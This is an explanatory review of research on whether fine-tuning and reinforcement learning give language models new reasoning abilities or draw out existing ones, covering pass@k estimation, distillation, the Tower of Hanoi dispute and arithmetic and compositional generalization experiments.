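A fine-tuned model may solve new questions, improve in other subjects and rely on its written steps, but it might have had these abilities before fine-tuning. To find out, researchers test how little training is enough to produce the gains, how often the starting checkpoint succeeds given many attempts, and whether the fine-tuned model can handle steps that were not in its training examples.

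### What small training sets suggest

Some models reason much better after training on very few examples. Yu and colleagues cite two 2025 projects, s1 and LIMO, as evidence that about a thousand carefully chosen examples can be enough. They also cite an experiment in which ten examples brought a substantial improvement, even though their content was corrupted.

A thousand solutions can't cover all the algebra, geometry and number theory that competition problems require, so the model must have learned most of it in pretraining. This makes elicitation, in which fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already had, a natural explanation. The ten corrupted examples are stronger evidence for elicitation because they contained little correct mathematics. The model could mainly learn from them to write a long trace before answering.

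A small training set doesn't prove that fine-tuning only drew out an ability the model already had. A thousand traces of 5,000 tokens each contain five million tokens to predict, and training often goes through them several times. A model that already has the component skills may also need only a few examples to learn a new one. A pupil who can multiply and subtract might learn long division from a handful of worked examples, despite not knowing how to do it before.

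Small training sets also don't achieve all the gains that training can. Sarwar and colleagues apparently started from a Qwen model already fine-tuned on the s1 examples, and its scores rose further after training on a million more traces. The extra gain could be a new skill or fuller elicitation of an existing one, so we can't tell which from the amount of data.

### Counting attempts with pass@k

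If the starting checkpoint already has an ability, it should succeed at least occasionally given many attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a question is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Making exactly *k* attempts gives an unstable estimate. Researchers therefore make a larger number of attempts, *n*, count the correct ones, *c*, and calculate

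$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The bottom of the fraction is the number of ways to pick *k* of the *n* attempts, and the top is the number of ways to pick *k* that are all wrong. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a question and 2 are correct. Pass@5 is then 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Using the 20% success rate directly would give 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. That shortcut is too low on average, while the formula is unbiased, meaning its average is the true value. For a whole test, researchers average the result over all the questions.

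Fine-tuning can raise pass@1 a great deal without changing pass@100. Suppose a test has ten problems and a model makes 200 attempts at each:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts at each of eight problems | 20 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Correct attempts at each of the other two | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| pass@1 | 8% | 48% |
| pass@100 | 80% | 80% |

The model has become six times as accurate on a single attempt, but it still solves the same eight problems. If training had instead produced 20 correct attempts at one of the other two problems and changed nothing else, pass@1 would have risen only from 8% to 9%, while pass@100 would have risen from 80% to 90%. The size of a gain in pass@1 therefore doesn't show whether the model can solve any new problems.

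### Reinforcement learning and the set of solvable problems

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics problems, and tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500.

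| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training nearly tripled accuracy on single attempts at the new Omni-MATH problems, but the share that the model could solve within 256 attempts fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. That drop is roughly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of questions. The share fell even on the 2,000 training problems, from 67.2% to 64.3%. The MATH-500 results are less informative, because the drop is only four problems and some of that test may have been in the pretraining data of Qwen2.5 models.

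Yue and colleagues also list which problems the models solved. On the 2024 AIME, the starting checkpoint solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the starting checkpoint had also solved. For another pair of models, they list about 50 programming problems. The starting checkpoint solved 23 of these and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting checkpoint had not solved.

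This is partly because reinforcement learning can make existing successes more common but gets no useful signal from a problem if every attempt fails. Making successful solutions more likely also leaves less probability for unusual ones, which other problems may need. To test this explanation, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the starting checkpoint's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting checkpoint's, so lack of variety explains only part of the loss.

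They go further and conclude that all the reasoning in the trained models' answers was already present in the starting checkpoints, but the evidence for this is thinner. A starting checkpoint gave high probability to solutions from its trained version, but they checked this on only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions each. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position, that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its starting checkpoint.

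### Fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions

A model trained on a teacher's solutions can learn from correct answers it didn't produce itself. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on traces from R1. The distilled model scored well above the starting model however many attempts both made, so it solved some problems that the starting model missed in the same number of attempts.

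Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, measured how varied models' solutions were. They collected 256 solutions per problem from published models on AIME and AMC questions, grouped solutions with similar text, and counted the groups. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of different wrong solutions and usually the number of different correct ones, though it gave Llama-3.1-8B more kinds of correct solution. Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's traces increased the number of different correct solutions but left many wrong ones in place. The researchers say this explains why supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning works well.

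The same pattern appeared with a small training set. After fine-tuning on the s1 examples, which had one solution per problem, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model produced more kinds of correct solution than before. Training on about a thousand examples can therefore do more than make a model repeat the solution it already preferred.

The models may have learned fewer new methods than the counts suggest. Matsutani and colleagues grouped solutions by the sequences of characters they shared, so two wordings of the same method could count as two solutions. Distilled models also write longer answers, whose wording can vary more. The published models had different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method.

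Answer length also makes the pass@k comparison uneven. The starting checkpoint, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, can handle only 4,096 tokens, while Matsutani and colleagues allowed the distilled model 16,000. A hundred attempts by the distilled model can therefore contain about four times as much reasoning as a hundred by the starting checkpoint. Some of the newly solved problems may only have needed longer answers.

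These distillation experiments used long traces from a strong reasoning model. Even if they show that distillation extends what a model can solve, they don't show that adding subquestions or plans to the examples would extend it further. To test that, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same teacher's solutions, one with the added structure and one without, and compare their pass@k at large values of *k*.

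### Lucky guesses and other limits of pass@k

Guessing becomes a serious problem as the number of attempts grows. A random guess at an AIME answer has a one in a thousand chance of being right, but 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴) of including at least one correct answer. On a test with four options per question, such as GPQA, ten random guesses have a 94% chance. Pass@k is therefore almost useless for multiple-choice tests unless somebody also checks the reasoning.

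Yue and colleagues tried to rule out lucky guesses on the AIME. They had the starting checkpoint answer without any written steps, and removed the 12 of 30 problems it got right only occasionally. The pass@k curves for the remaining 18 looked similar to those for the full set.

They then read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The starting checkpoint had reached the right answer to seven. Five of these had at least one sound solution, one was unclear, and one had only faulty solutions. The trained model had sound solutions for four of six. On the hardest GSM8K questions, the starting checkpoint had a sound solution for 24 of 25 and the trained model for 23 of 25. These checks suggest that most of the successes were real, but the AIME sample is very small. Programming tests give better evidence, because a program is very unlikely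 to pass a full set of checks by luck.

The choice of *k* also matters, because pass@k doesn't measure a fixed limit on what a model can do. Suppose the starting checkpoint solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. Its pass@256 is 2.5%, so it will usually appear unable to solve the problem. If training raises the success rate to once in 100, pass@256 becomes 92%. The problem looks newly solvable, although training only made an existing solution more common. A rise in pass@k is therefore better evidence of new ability than a rise in pass@1, but doesn't prove that the ability is new.

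A higher pass@1 is useful even if pass@k stays flat at large k, because a user who asks a question once is more likely to get a correct answer. A correct answer that appears once in 256 attempts helps only if somebody can recognize it.

### The dispute over long puzzles

An alternative to counting attempts is to take problems with a known solution method and make them longer. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, did this with puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. Reasoning models solved the small versions, but their accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size. The researchers took this as a sign of basic limits in the models' reasoning.

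Critics objected that the test required a full list of moves. A tower of *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 discs, and writing them all out would exceed the models' output limits. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study also had no solution. The failures on those puzzles therefore didn't show that the models lacked a method.

The study is now mainly of historical interest. Leading AI systems have since solved open mathematical problems, and even small models can learn to carry out long sequences of steps. In an arithmetic experiment from 2026, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on written-out steps solved 94.5% of problems that took 96 operations.

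### Splitting steps that training had merged

That experiment comes from *Zipping the Thought* (Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether a model can break a problem into smaller steps than its training examples did. Each problem is a chain of additions, subtractions and multiplications. The model keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23, so the numbers stay small and a random guess is right 4.3% of the time.

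Suppose a problem starts with 3, adds 4, multiplies by 2, then subtracts 5. Written one operation at a time, the solution is 3 + 4 = 7, 7 × 2 = 14, 14 − 5 = 9. In the merged form, each step contains two operations, so the first step is (3 + 4) × 2 = 14. This leaves the subtraction on its own, and a model that has seen only paired operations has no example of how to handle it.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on merged solutions to problems with 8, 16 or 24 operations, so the operations always divided into pairs. The models did well on longer problems of the same kind. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, solved 92.3% of problems with 96 operations, four times the number in its longest training examples. But on problems with an odd number of operations, accuracy stayed close to chance, even after 384,000 training examples.

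The models then went through reinforcement learning on problems with 9, 11, 13 or 15 operations, without seeing worked solutions. They learned to solve problems with odd numbers of operations, including much longer ones. Their answers became longer as the rewards began to rise, then shorter again. Matsutani and colleagues think the models first split many of the pairs, then learned to split only where an operation was left over. Reinforcement learning brought no improvement when the supervised stage had used answers without any steps, so even merged steps helped the models learn at this later stage.

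The printed examples show that a model could succeed without splitting steps. The Qwen model ended with a single operation, 10 + 2 = 12. The Llama model trained on merged steps wrote 10 × 1 + 2 = 12, where the needless multiplication kept the step at two operations. The padding is a clever solution to an unfamiliar problem, but it isn't the same as learning to write smaller steps.

It is also unclear whether the ability was new. Qwen and Llama could surely add 10 and 2 before any of this training. Supervised fine-tuning may have given them a rigid habit of working in pairs, and reinforcement learning may have loosened it. If so, reinforcement learning restored an ability that fine-tuning had hidden. The experiment still shows that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model unable to use a simpler step than those in its examples, which matters to anyone choosing the size of the steps in a training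 set.

The same study tested a format closer to solving subproblems. The model split each chain into sections, worked on them separately and combined the results. After training on problems with 8 and 16 operations, it failed on problems with 32, 64 and 128. Models that worked straight through the chain in either direction generalized to the longer problems, although working backwards took more training data. More decomposition is therefore not always better, but there is little reason to work on sections of these chains separately, because each step needs only the previous result. Matsutani and colleagues did not test problems with independent branches, where subproblems might help more.

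### Combining skills learned separately

In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ruled out existing abilities by training small models from scratch. Any ability the models showed therefore came from training in the experiment.

The training data described 2,000 artificial entities and 200 relations between them. One fact might be that Ada's teacher is Ben, and another that Ben's home town is Corby. A two-step question asks for the home town of Ada's teacher. The researchers included all the individual facts in training but kept 5% of them out of the two-step training questions. They used two-step questions built from those facts to test whether the model could combine facts it had learned only separately.

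A model trained to give the answer directly eventually solved new questions built from the other 95% of facts, but it made no progress on questions built from the set-aside facts, even after millions of training steps. Another model learned to write the middle entity, Ben in this example, before the answer. It reached almost perfect accuracy on new questions built from the 95% within about 4,000 steps and also improved substantially on questions built from the set-aside facts.

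Yao and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the error. For a question *X*, written steps *C* and an answer *Y*, and assuming the model has fully learned the familiar kinds of question, the limit is

$$\text{error}^2 \le \frac{2R^2\alpha}{N}\Big[D\big(P_{\text{new}}(C \mid X) \,\|\, P_{\text{train}}(C \mid X)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{C}\, D\big(P_{\text{new}}(Y \mid X, C) \,\|\, P_{\text{train}}(Y \mid X, C)\big)\Big]$$

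*N* is the number of training examples, α is the share of test questions that need new combinations, and *R* reflects how much the loss can vary. *D* measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The first term in the brackets compares the steps the new questions need with those in training, and the second compares how answers follow from the steps. If both match, the limit falls to zero, even when the whole combination is new.

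The formula may also explain why merged steps caused trouble in *Zipping the Thought*. A problem with an odd number of operations needs a single-operation step, which never appears in the training solutions, so the first term is large. Because the formula gives only an upper limit, a large value means that success is no longer guaranteed, but it doesn't prove that the model will fail.

The two experiments are compatible because they test different things. Yao and colleagues' model had practised each fact separately, and each question named the two relations in the order to use them, so the model had to combine the parts but not decide how to split the problem. In the arithmetic experiment, the fine-tuning examples never showed the parts separately. Supervised training on written steps can therefore teach a model to combine familiar parts in new ways, but there is much less evidence that it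 teaches a model to identify the parts.

Other research is less favourable to supervised fine-tuning, even for combining skills. Matsutani and colleagues cite three studies in which models trained this way failed on new combinations of skills they already had, while models trained with reinforcement learning succeeded. Yu and colleagues cite work in which models trained on the shortest solutions did not learn to backtrack after a wrong step, whereas models trained with reinforcement learning did.

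Yao and colleagues' test is hard to repeat with a pretrained model because it relied on knowing exactly which facts the model had learned and which combinations it had never seen. They acknowledge that the simple skills behind a real problem are much harder to identify. With most pretrained models, nobody outside the developer can check which combinations were in the training data.
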